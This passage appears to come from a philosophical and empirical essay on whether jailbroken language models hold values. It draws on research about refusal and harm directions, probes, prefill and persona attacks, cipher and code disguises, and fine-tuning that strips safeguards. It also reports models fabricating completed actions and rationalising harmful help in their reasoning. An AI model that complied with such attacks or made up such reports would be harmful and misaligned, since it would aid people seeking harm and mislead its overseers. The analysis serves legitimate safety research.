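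Pettit expects honesty or love to hold only while the reasons for it still apply, nothing weightier overrides them, and the person can still act on them. He also does not count a failure against someone who has a proper excuse. These limits would excuse a model for answering a request whose harm it could not detect, and perhaps for answering in what looked like a real emergency, but not for giving in to flattery.

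Critics have found a gap in Pettit's account. A fortune hunter may be attentive to a wealthy partner for years and stop caring when the money runs out. If losing a disposition doesn't count against earlier love, the fortune hunter's attentions qualify as love. To rule this out, Pettit would have to distinguish acceptable reasons for losing the disposition from unacceptable ones, and robustness alone would not determine what counts as love. Anyone judging a jailbroken model has to make the same distinction. Testers can measure how often an attack works, but deciding whether a caring agent should have withstood it is partly a moral judgement.

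Pettit is also concerned with what other people gain from someone's honesty or love, which is slightly different from what it is for that person to value something. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies robustness to values more directly. In Zare's account, a value-like disposition should shape perception, planning and action despite superficial changes, persist when no immediate approval is available, and fit with the agent's other commitments. Many jailbreaks change little more than the surface of a request, so a model that falls for them does badly by this standard.

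People also often fail to act on their values. A dieter who values being healthy may eat the cake anyway, which philosophers call weakness of will. We accept that the dieter has the value because it shows in other ways, such as declining dessert on other occasions or planning a route home that avoids the bakery. But if the dieter eats every cake on offer and never does anything to avoid the next one, we will stop believing that they value being healthy. A person can therefore fail to act on a value in a particular case and still have it, as long as it influences other things they do.

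An apology after a forbidden answer is weak evidence of such an influence in a model, since the model learned from a great deal of human text in which people apologise. It would be stronger evidence if the model left out the most dangerous part of an answer when it was clearly able to supply that part and nothing in the prompt encouraged the omission.

### Situationism and local traits

A more radical reply is that hardly anyone's character is robust. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. About six in ten of those with time to spare offered help, but only one in ten of those in the greatest hurry did. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on findings like this, along with Stanley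 Milgram's experiments on obedience, to argue that situations explain much of what people usually credit to character, a position known as situationism.

Harman concluded that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), proposed that people have local traits, which belong to narrow kinds of situation. For example, in an old study, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one kind of situation poorly predicted honesty in another. Yet children who copied from an answer key once were likely to do so again on a similar test, so they had stable dispositions that were narrower than honesty.

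Defenders of character reply that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, and that behaviour looks much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. Others say that virtue was always thought to be rare, or that a hurried student might have cared about both the stranger and the people waiting for the talk. These replies have some force, but anyone who denies that a model has values because an odd situation can change its behaviour has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to most people.

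Local traits suit language models fairly well, since a model may be reliable in plain English but not in verse. But it is hard to say how narrow a trait can be before it stops being interesting. A disposition to avoid harm in everyday conversation is still a concern with harm. Describing a disposition to avoid harm "in prompts without code, verse, fiction or spelling mistakes" only lists the attacks that have worked so far. A useful local trait should let us predict how the model will behave in untested situations.

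### Whether models have attitudes at all

All of this assumes that a model could have a value at all. A common argument against that assumption starts from the same evidence as the missing-value reading. The argument is that if a model seems to have a mental capacity but fails when the task changes slightly, it never had the capacity. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and treat it as an inference to the best explanation. For example, if a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the best explanation may be that the student memorised the answers.

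They accept the form of the argument but think people apply it too quickly. Besides the gap between competence and performance, they point to people's systematic errors. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, but nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Another problem is deciding how precisely to define a mental state before testing for it. For example, human beliefs usually come with discomfort at contrary evidence, but it is unclear whether this is part of what a belief is or just a fact about humans.

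This defence works better for beliefs and reasoning than for values. Missing the switch from Noah to Moses doesn't count against someone's ability to reason, because the familiar story came to mind too fast. A model that gives harmful help because the user insisted may have made no comparable slip. Grzankowski and colleagues show that one failure can't prove a model has no attitudes, but explaining away a failure to act on a value takes a further argument.

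They also examine the objection that a model merely predicts the next token. They argue that this explains its behaviour at one level, as neurons explain a person's, and that neither explanation rules out another in terms of beliefs and desires. The fact that developers trained a model to refuse doesn't settle whether it has values either, since people also learn their values from others.

Whether a model could have desires depends on the theory of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish theories that mention only behaviour and thought from those that also require conscious feeling. If a theory ties desire to pleasure, a system without feelings can't have desires. They argue that some existing systems do have desires on Stalnaker's theory. Their main example is a language agent, which is a language model with added memory and planning. The agent lived in a simulated town and had the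 goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. It would be hard to explain this behaviour without mentioning the party. However, the agent had this goal because its designers wrote it into the agent's description, and the same model would have pursued a different goal if they had written that instead. The example is therefore better evidence that the whole agent had a desire than that the underlying model had a value.

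Zare sets a higher standard, under which emotional character requires internal states that matter to the system's own functioning, a continuous history, and a lasting model of itself to which its values belong. Current language models don't meet these conditions. Many dispositionalists would find the conditions too strict for values, and Zare admits to arguing that they are necessary without demonstrating it.

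Zare's narrower argument, which matters more for jailbreaks, is that the outputs testers sample don't uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them. A refusal might come from a stable concern about harm, a cue that suggests a test is under way, or a strategy of deceiving the testers. Likewise, a forbidden answer could come from indifference, confusion, or an overridden concern about harm. If a jailbroken model refuses again in a fresh conversation, that is also weak evidence of its dispositions. Zare notes that any system drifts back once a disturbance stops, so recovery is informative only in comparison with a system that behaves the same way in ordinary tests for a different reason.

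Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits through behaviour alone, which avoids the question of hidden causes. They treat a trait as a score for a set of prompts and responses, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to a given value when researchers draw new sets of prompts from the same distribution. The definition also covers intention. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. The model intended the ambulance to come if it would change its advice on learning that one was already on the way.

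The same team distinguished stationary traits, which stay constant during an interaction, from reflective ones, which mirror the model's earlier behavior in that interaction. They found that harmfulness could be stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance exploit a reflective trait.

On this definition, asking whether a model is harmless makes no sense until someone specifies the mix of prompts. A model may be consistently harmless on everyday requests and consistently harmful on jailbreaks, and neither result counts as its true character. This discourages testers from claiming more than they have measured. But if two models give the same responses for different internal reasons, the definition assigns them the same traits, so it can't distinguish a masked value from a missing one.

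### Four possible verdicts

Suppose again that the publisher's chatbot refuses to reveal the endings of detective novels but gives one away in a quiz. On the missing-value reading, the chatbot doesn't value keeping endings secret, and its refusals only mimic concern for the reader. If so, nothing else it does, such as warning readers away from a review that gives away the ending, would suggest that it cares about spoilers.

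The chatbot might instead have a local value. In conversation it keeps endings secret however the reader asks, even for films it was never trained on, but in quizzes it doesn't treat the fact that an answer would spoil a film as a reason to do anything differently. This conclusion is justified only if the quiz format is what makes the difference, so that the chatbot also gives endings away in new quizzes and keeps them secret in other new formats.

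If the value is weak, the chatbot treats the fact that something is a spoiler as a reason not to say it in every context, even in quizzes, but gives that reason little weight. It should then reveal spoilers more often as the pressure increases, whatever form the pressure takes. On David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory, something has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of possible cases, and one thing can be more strongly disposed than another. The attack success rate doesn't reliably measure this strength, because attackers choose cases where they expect to succeed and there is no agreed way to weight the endless possible cases against each other.

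A masked value would be strong enough to protect the ending if a particular obstacle were removed. Perhaps the long run of quiz questions puts the chatbot into a temporary state in which its concern for the reader can't affect the answer key. If so, the chatbot should leave out the murderer's name once that state is cleared, even if it is given no new reason to keep the secret. If the obstacle is a lasting part of the chatbot, Handfield and Bird would deny that the chatbot has a masked value in quizzes, though it might still have a local value in conversation.

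## What a model registers about a request while it complies

A chatbot can't withhold a spoiler for being a spoiler unless something in it registers that the text is one. If it reveals an answer key without registering that the key names the murderer, the lapse is weak evidence about its values. If it did register this, we need to know why that made no difference. Researchers can't read a model's values directly, but they can measure whether its internal states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and several teams have done so during successful attacks.

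### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which carries information about that token and the ones before it. We can picture the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Requests that the model processes in similar ways tend to produce points that are close together.

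Researchers run the model on many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record these hidden states, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe also does well on new requests, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, although the model may not use it.

A direction is simpler still. Researchers average the hidden states for the harmful requests, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract:

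*v = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests)*

Here *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and *v* points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. The further a new request's hidden state lies along *v*, the more it resembles the harmful examples. Researchers can also add a multiple of *v* to the hidden states while the model runs, which they call steering. This makes a request resemble the harmful examples more closely. They can also remove the part of the hidden state that lies along *v*. If the model then behaves differently, the direction has some influence on behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

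Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but the models also usually refused the harmful ones, so the direction could just as well represent the tendency to refuse as the model's sense of harm.

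### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these extra tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

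At the end of the request, a model's hidden states grouped requests by harmfulness. By the end of the prompt, they grouped requests by whether the model would answer or refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay close to refused harmful requests at the first position, but closer to answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The directions from the two positions were also quite different, with a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

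Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions meant different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". When the request was harmful, steering against the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

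This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how a model judges a request. The refusal direction's role is less clear, because "No" can be either an honest answer to the question or a refusal. A reader made this point in a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the research, arguing that a true refusal would mean declining to answer at all. According to the reply, the direction may indeed work in a shallower way, by making the model produce words that refusals usually contain. If so, finding this direction in a model is little evidence that the model decides to decline, let alone that a value lies behind the decision.

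The team then measured both signals on jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was generally weak, but the harm signal was still strong for some kinds of jailbreak. A detector they built from the harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier. So when persuasion works on Qwen2, the model's internal states usually still mark the request as harmful.

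### What a probe may be picking up

A probe can classify requests correctly by detecting something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training, but many failed on other collections. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar collection. On the familiar collections, a crude method that counted words and used no information from inside a model did almost as well as the probes.

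To find out what the probes were detecting, the team replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of the new requests as malicious. When the team reworded these harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes were evidently detecting the phrasing typical of questions in harmful datasets. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

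A model may represent harm even when a probe for it is bad, since the probe may have picked up an easier clue in the same hidden state. A high reading therefore needs independent support before we conclude that the model registered the harm. Zhao's added question provides some, because steering changed the model's own answer about harm, not just a classifier's output.

There may also be no single harmfulness direction for a probe to find. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction can vary across categories of risk. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a forum study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, also found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. Another forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, raises the possibility that what looks like one general direction comes from confusing a request's style with its content. A model might therefore register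 one kind of harm reliably and miss another.

### Which attacks weaken the harm signal

Attacks differ in how much of the harm signal they leave. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during three kinds of successful attack. Giving the model an unscrupulous persona left the harm signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. In the third attack, a second model kept rewriting the request until the target complied, and Llama's harm signal fell below its level for ordinary harmless requests. The team suggests that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

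A model that answers such a rewritten request has an excuse that a model playing an unscrupulous character lacks, because its internal reading of the prompt didn't mark the request as harmful. Llama complied during this attack even though its refusal signal was active, so that signal, whatever it represents, isn't enough to produce a refusal. The pattern was less clear in Qwen, where rewritten requests still had moderate to high readings on both directions at the layer the researchers plotted.

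The excuse that a model missed the harm in a request is weaker once it starts to write. Chua and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm signal was about as strong as in other harmful replies. It also returned under the code disguise, though less strongly. The models had sometimes missed the harm in the request, but they registered it in their own answers and carried on. The refusal signal returned too, but the researchers think it came too late to change a reply already under way. If a person agreed to run an errand and realised halfway through that it was part of a burglary, we would excuse them for agreeing but not for finishing it.

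The team obtained the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with ordinary helpful ones. These differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so the direction may partly reflect the presence of a dangerous topic.

The researchers then trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful requests. Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen, and the models still refused few harmless requests. But the code disguise's success rate in Llama fell only from 35% to 29%, probably because there was so little harm signal for the training to strengthen.

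The training may have created the connection between the two signals rather than removed an obstacle from a concern that was already there. It included explicit examples of refusal and was designed to link the two signals. The new connection was also not very durable, as attackers with access to the model's parameters could break it with about 160 harmful training examples.

### When the attacker supplies the opening words

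Alex Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* studies an attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The model refused all 100 harmful requests in the test without the attack, but only 3% with it. On a probe that scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that the model answered averaged 0.975, while harmless requests averaged 0.055. Three other models of up to 3.8 billion parameters gave similar results, and a 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 15%.

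Part of this result is true by construction. This type of model processes text from left to right, so later words can't change the hidden states of earlier ones. Kwon took the reading at the last token of the prompt, just before the attacker's words. As Kwon points out, the reading is therefore the same with and without the attack. The useful finding is that the reading was high, so the model's compliance was not due to a failure to detect the harm. Kwon also reports an average of 0.966 for refused requests. But the attack left almost no refusals to measure, so this figure comes from harmful requests in the ordinary condition and could hardly have differed much from 0.975.

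Kwon's probe was unlikely to be detecting that the model was about to refuse, even though Zhao's team found the signal for refusal at the end of the prompt. In another of Kwon's tests, the model wrongly refused 59% of a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, yet the probe gave them an average score of only about 0.23. A more serious limitation is that the probe depended on phrasing. Its scores averaged 0.97 on harmful requests like those in its training data but only 0.49 on harmful requests from another collection.

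A weaker version of the attack is more informative, because its outcome could vary. Kwon replaced the agreeable opening with one that merely acknowledged the request. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and it tended to refuse the ones with higher harm scores. The scores predicted its choice with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The length of the request and the number of alarming words were almost no help in predicting its choice. The sample is small, and Kwon did not hold the requests' topic or severity fixed. Still, the harm signal seems to have influenced the model somewhat under mild pressure and to have lost that influence under strong pressure. We would expect this from a weak value, but also from a weak habit of refusing whatever registers as harmful.

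Kwon also investigated how a few supplied words can have such a large effect. As a model writes, it draws on earlier parts of the text through a process called attention. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied words, the model's refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking a comparable amount of attention to other text had no such effect. The supplied words therefore seem to have been suppressing a safety mechanism that was still present.

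A control experiment suggests instead that the attack mostly exploits ordinary text prediction, in which a reply that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Kwon repeated the procedure on the base version of the same model, which had no trained refusals to suppress. Blocking attention to the supplied words reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the comparison condition left it at 64%. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 68% to 30%. Post-training had a fairly small additional effect. When the block made compliance less likely, the post-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

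The control supports the blocked-value reading in one respect, because the obstacle is a general tendency to continue a text. That tendency exists before any refusal training, so nobody invented it to excuse this failure. But the result gives little support to the idea that the attack has to overpower a strong concern. In these models, refusal looks more like a fallback for when the opening of the reply doesn't already commit the model to an answer.

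Kwon could also produce refusals by adding the harm direction to the hidden states of the reply, without changing the supplied words. This raised the refusal rate to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Copying in the broader internal state from the model's ordinary refusals raised the rate to 74% and only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. These edits show which changes are enough to restore refusal. But the second edit supplies the refusing state itself, so it doesn't show whether the model had its own reason to refuse.

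### Three altered models

Attackers who can download a model can alter its parameters instead of its input. This isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, but it lets researchers compare models that behave equally badly for different internal reasons. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. They trained some to imitate harmful answers, trained others by rewarding harmful answers the models produced themselves, and edited the parameters of the rest to suppress the refusal direction. All the altered models came close to the maximum on a five-point scale of harmful compliance.

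The researchers then asked the models to rate harmful requests without carrying them out. The ratings covered how far each request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. The copies trained through rewards did about as well as the original models. They rated requests as ones an assistant should refuse, even though they carried out the same requests when asked directly. The copies trained by imitation had largely lost the ability to judge requests. Suppressing the refusal direction damaged this ability somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

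In another test, the researchers told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. The table gives the average harmfulness of their answers on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Alteration | Qwen, before and after the reminder | Llama, before and after the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for harmful answers | 5.00 → 1.00 | 5.00 → 2.70 |
| Imitation of harmful answers | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |
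| Suppressed refusal direction | moderate fall | larger fall |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the reminder works on the reward-trained models because they still recognise harm, and that it has a "negligible" effect on the imitation-trained ones. The Qwen results fit this well, but the Llama results do not. The imitation-trained Llama copy's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the reward-trained copy's, and ended up lower.

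The imitation-trained Llama may have become too damaged for the comparison to mean much. Its score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 68.3% to zero on a programming test. Some of its less harmful answers may have just been less coherent. If so, the claim that its recognition of harm had collapsed could still be true, but the reminder would be a poor measure of recognition, because a low harmfulness score could come from either reflection or confusion. Kabir and Tiganj also note that they trained each model only once and couldn't fully match the amount of training across methods, so some of the damage may be due to how long or how fast the imitation training ran.

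The reward-trained models had become compliant about nearly everything, not just harmful requests. They claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing, and they made up information about things that don't exist. On a test of such fabrication, Llama's error rate rose from 16% to 97%. A little extra training on admitting when a request was impossible brought the rate down to 2%, but Llama remained about as willing to answer harmful requests. Models rewarded for harmful answers in a single category also complied with harmful requests in nearly all the others. Rewarding compliance had apparently made the models act on requests regardless of what they registered about them.

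### Is a jailbroken model simply impaired?

A jailbreak's long and confusing instructions might leave a model too little capacity to exercise good judgement, much as drink makes a person worse at arithmetic. If so, the model should also become worse at unrelated tasks.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology benchmarks and measured how much accuracy each Claude model lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think at maximum length. With a jailbreak, it still scored higher than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

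Much of the loss came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Weaker models often couldn't decode them. Every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under attacks based on role-play or inserted instructions, which don't hide the words of the request. An attack designed to get past Anthropic's safeguard classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The team suspects that the model can ignore the added text and answer the question.

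General impairment therefore explains less as models improve, and it never explained role-play well. Greater ability may even make some attacks more effective. The code disguise in *HARC* worked 35% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 69% on the 70-billion-parameter version. *HARC* attributes the greater compliance of larger models partly to their better understanding of the attackers' prompts. It would be odd to blame impairment for a failure that becomes more common as models become more capable.

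Jailbreaks still impair performance somewhat. Claude models lost more accuracy on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, several jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, although the test used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The researchers also scored each jailbreak by the best of ten ways of asking the question. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could achieve, but it understates the loss of performance in a typical jailbroken conversation.

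A more basic limitation is that the biology questions were harmless. The model had no reason to refuse them, so the experiment measured how the attacker's wording affects its knowledge of biology, not its judgement about harm. Zhu and colleagues rule out the excuse that a strong model under attack is too confused to think at all, but an attack could still disrupt the model's judgement about harm, as the rewriting attack disrupted Llama's harm signal, and leave its knowledge intact.

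These Claude models are also far more capable than the models whose internal states researchers have examined in this way. Outsiders need a model's parameters to measure its hidden states, so they work with open models. Most of those described here have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and came out in 2023 or 2024, though Chua's team repeated some of its work on models with about 70 billion. The leading models of late 2026 have had much more safety training, which may have tied their recognition of harm more closely to refusal. They also often reason at length before replying, which gives them more chance to act on what they recognise. Kwon found that supplied opening words worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still refused 24% of harmful requests, but it would be rash to extrapolate from this to models many times larger.

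### Recognising harm and caring about it

The reward-trained models suggest that a model can recognise a harmful request without caring about harm. They are poor candidates for caring about it, because their training favoured harmful answers and they complied almost without exception. Yet they still judged the requests as accurately as before. So when a model recognises that a request is harmful and answers it anyway, that recognition is not enough to show that the model has the right value but was kept from acting on it.

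A defender could reply that the models do care and that the training only masks it. But Handfield and Bird would not count this as a mask, because the training changed the models' parameters and so became a lasting feature of them. The defender might also cite the reward-trained Qwen, which gave harmless answers after a single reminder. But the reminder was an instruction, and a model trained to comply with nearly any request might well comply with that one.

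We would expect a model to recognize harmful requests even if it had no concern about harm, just as a swindler can recognize fraud without objecting to it. A model trained to predict human writing reads many discussions of what is dangerous, illegal or cruel, and it needs some grasp of these categories to predict what comes next. This doesn't show whether it treats them as reasons for its own behaviour.

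Evidence that a model recognized a request as harmful can therefore count against the claim that it has values. A disguise that hides the harm can explain why the model complied, but if the harm signal is as strong as ever, anyone defending the claim needs another explanation. This makes the persona attack more troubling than the code disguise, at least until the reply begins and some of the harm signal returns in both.

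Recognizing harm supports the claim that a model cares only if it affects what the model does. In ordinary post-trained models, it has some effect. Steering along the harmfulness direction leads them to refuse, and stronger harm signals went with more refusals under Kwon's weakened attack. This gives the blocked-value reading some support. But the evidence shows an effect only on whether the model refuses, and a trained reflex linking harm to refusal would have the same effect.

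A model's words about harm are weaker evidence of what it registers than its internal states are. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) scores harmful help separately depending on whether the answer openly acknowledges the harm, and warns that this label records only what the answer says, not what the model recognised internally. A warning also doesn't cancel the help that comes with it. Some of the models in Kwon's experiments noted that an activity was illegal and then explained how to do it.

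A model's written reasoning can reveal more about what it registers. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, justified answering harmful requests in their reasoning, though the user had not tried to deceive them. In one example, a model wrote that a request about stealing credit card details was problematic, then wrote that the user must want the information for security purposes, and helped. Other models wrote that the question was hypothetical or meant for fiction.

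In a person, this kind of rationalising would suggest that the rule still mattered somewhat to them, because people seldom invent excuses for things they don't mind doing. But a model may have picked up the habit from the many excuses in its training text, and the written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. Researchers could check by having the user rule out the excuse in advance, for instance by stating that the request has nothing to do with security work or fiction. If the model then refused, it had probably complied before partly because of the excuse, and needed the excuse because it gave the harm some weight. If it complied just as readily, or made up another excuse, its first remark that the request was problematic probably had little effect on what it did.

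## When a model's own norms conflict

A model that recognises harm in a request and answers anyway may have been following another norm. Post-training teaches models to help people and to avoid harming them, and a single request can call for both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* cites a 2023 paper by Wei and co-authors for the idea that jailbreaks exploit competing training objectives. Millière develops this idea into an argument about what post-training gives a model and what it leaves out.

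### From conflicting norms to shallow dispositions

A model's norms conflict when it can't follow all of them at once. Any two of the usual three (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) can conflict. A full answer to a dangerous question is helpful but may lead to harm. Accurate information can also be dangerous, so a model may have to leave out part of the truth to keep people safe. A model trained to please its user may agree with the user's mistakes, which is a kind of helpfulness but isn't honest.

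Attackers exploit such conflicts by making refusal seem damaging or harm seem irrelevant. They may claim that a teacher urgently needs the material for a class, or set the request in a story whose characters recognise no rules. Because the model follows whichever tendency the wording activates more strongly, Millière concludes that post-training has not given it the ability to work out which norm should prevail.

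Millière's argument depends mainly on his claim about wording. Any harmful request sets helpfulness against harmlessness, including the plain ones that models refuse, so a conflict alone can't explain why a jailbreak works. If Millière is right, adding urgency or sympathy should change what the model does even when the likely harm and benefit stay the same. If the model were weighing the norms, its choice should depend mainly on the harm and benefit. His examples don't fully separate these possibilities because the attackers' stories usually change the likely harm and benefit too, as when a request is for teaching material that really would benefit a class.

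In his 2023 paper, Millière considers a fixed ranking of the norms that puts harmlessness first, and replies that this is surprisingly hard to achieve in practice, given how language models work and how developers train them. Such a ranking would also make a model refuse many reasonable questions, because people can use almost any useful knowledge to hurt someone. And it wouldn't protect against an attack that makes harm seem irrelevant.

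### Duties that can lose

Millière bases his idea of what is missing on a distinction the philosopher W. D. Ross drew in 1930 between prima facie duties and what a person ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty carries some weight but can give way to a weightier one. In Ross's example, someone can keep a promise only by failing to prevent a serious accident. The duty to keep the promise is real, but the duty to prevent harm is stronger here, so all things considered the person ought to prevent the accident.

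The publisher's chatbot could face a similar conflict. Suppose a reader writes that the last page of a second-hand copy is missing and asks who the murderer is. The chatbot has reasons both to keep the secret and to tell, but it should probably tell, because this reader has finished the rest of the book and can't get the ending from it. If another reader says only that the matter is terribly urgent, the chatbot should refuse, because an unexplained claim of urgency adds very little to the case for telling. A chatbot that treats these two readers alike doesn't seem to be weighing the reasons for and against telling.

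On Ross's view, a duty still counts when another duty outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to prevent an accident may still care about keeping promises, and someone who misjudges which duty matters more and keeps the promise may still care about preventing the accident. A model could likewise have a norm against harm, give it some weight and still reach the wrong answer.

Jailbreaks rarely pose a conflict as hard as the one in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Some philosophers think that a few conflicts like hers have no right answer. But helping a teacher with a lesson plan clearly doesn't justify giving working instructions for a weapon.

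### Safety in the first few words

Millière calls post-training shallow partly because it makes harmful knowledge harder to reach without removing it. He relies on work by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written out and compared a post-trained model's predictions with its base version's at each token. In both model families they tested, Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the post-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

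Llama 2 also began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request in those words rarely go on to fulfil it. Post-training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with an apology.

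A simple equation shows why this is enough to pass an ordinary test:

*P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)*

If training brings the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero too, even if the second factor stays at 1. An attacker who supplies the opening of the reply bypasses the first factor. Llama 2 produced harmful replies in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first forty.

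Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the training almost never penalises what would follow one. Similarly, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives mathematically that the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens and that later predictions remain close to the base model's.

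To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. After further training that included these examples, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful reply worked in only 2.8% of cases. The training was less effective against attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a different training method that nearly tripled a measure of how strongly models resist harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens.

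*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model can still assess harm deep into a harmful reply. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn there, the model's internal states at those tokens clearly separated harmful content from harmless. This fits the blocked-value reading, since the assessment was available all along. But the inserted tokens also return the model to the start of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect, so the result fits the shallow account equally well.

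Millière is mainly concerned with a different kind of depth from depth within a reply. He objects that post-training reinforces responses to particular kinds of prompt, which generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations. A model might learn to break off a harmful answer at the fortieth token and still be deceived by the teacher's story. A decision that appears in the first word of a reply can also be thoughtful, just as a jury may argue for a week before announcing a one-word verdict.

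Some recent methods try to start a reply with something better than an apology. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model open with an explicit assessment and a decision, which control the rest of the reply. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 training examples. Anthropic has proposed training a model on documents that discuss its guidelines and the reasons for them before showing it examples of good behaviour, because examples alone can leave unclear which principle they illustrate. All three methods give the model more to reason with, but none of these results shows that it weighs one norm against another.

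### What deliberation would require

Millière lists four things a model would have to do, at a minimum, to deliberate about conflicting norms:

- detect the conflict reliably, even in an unfamiliar situation;
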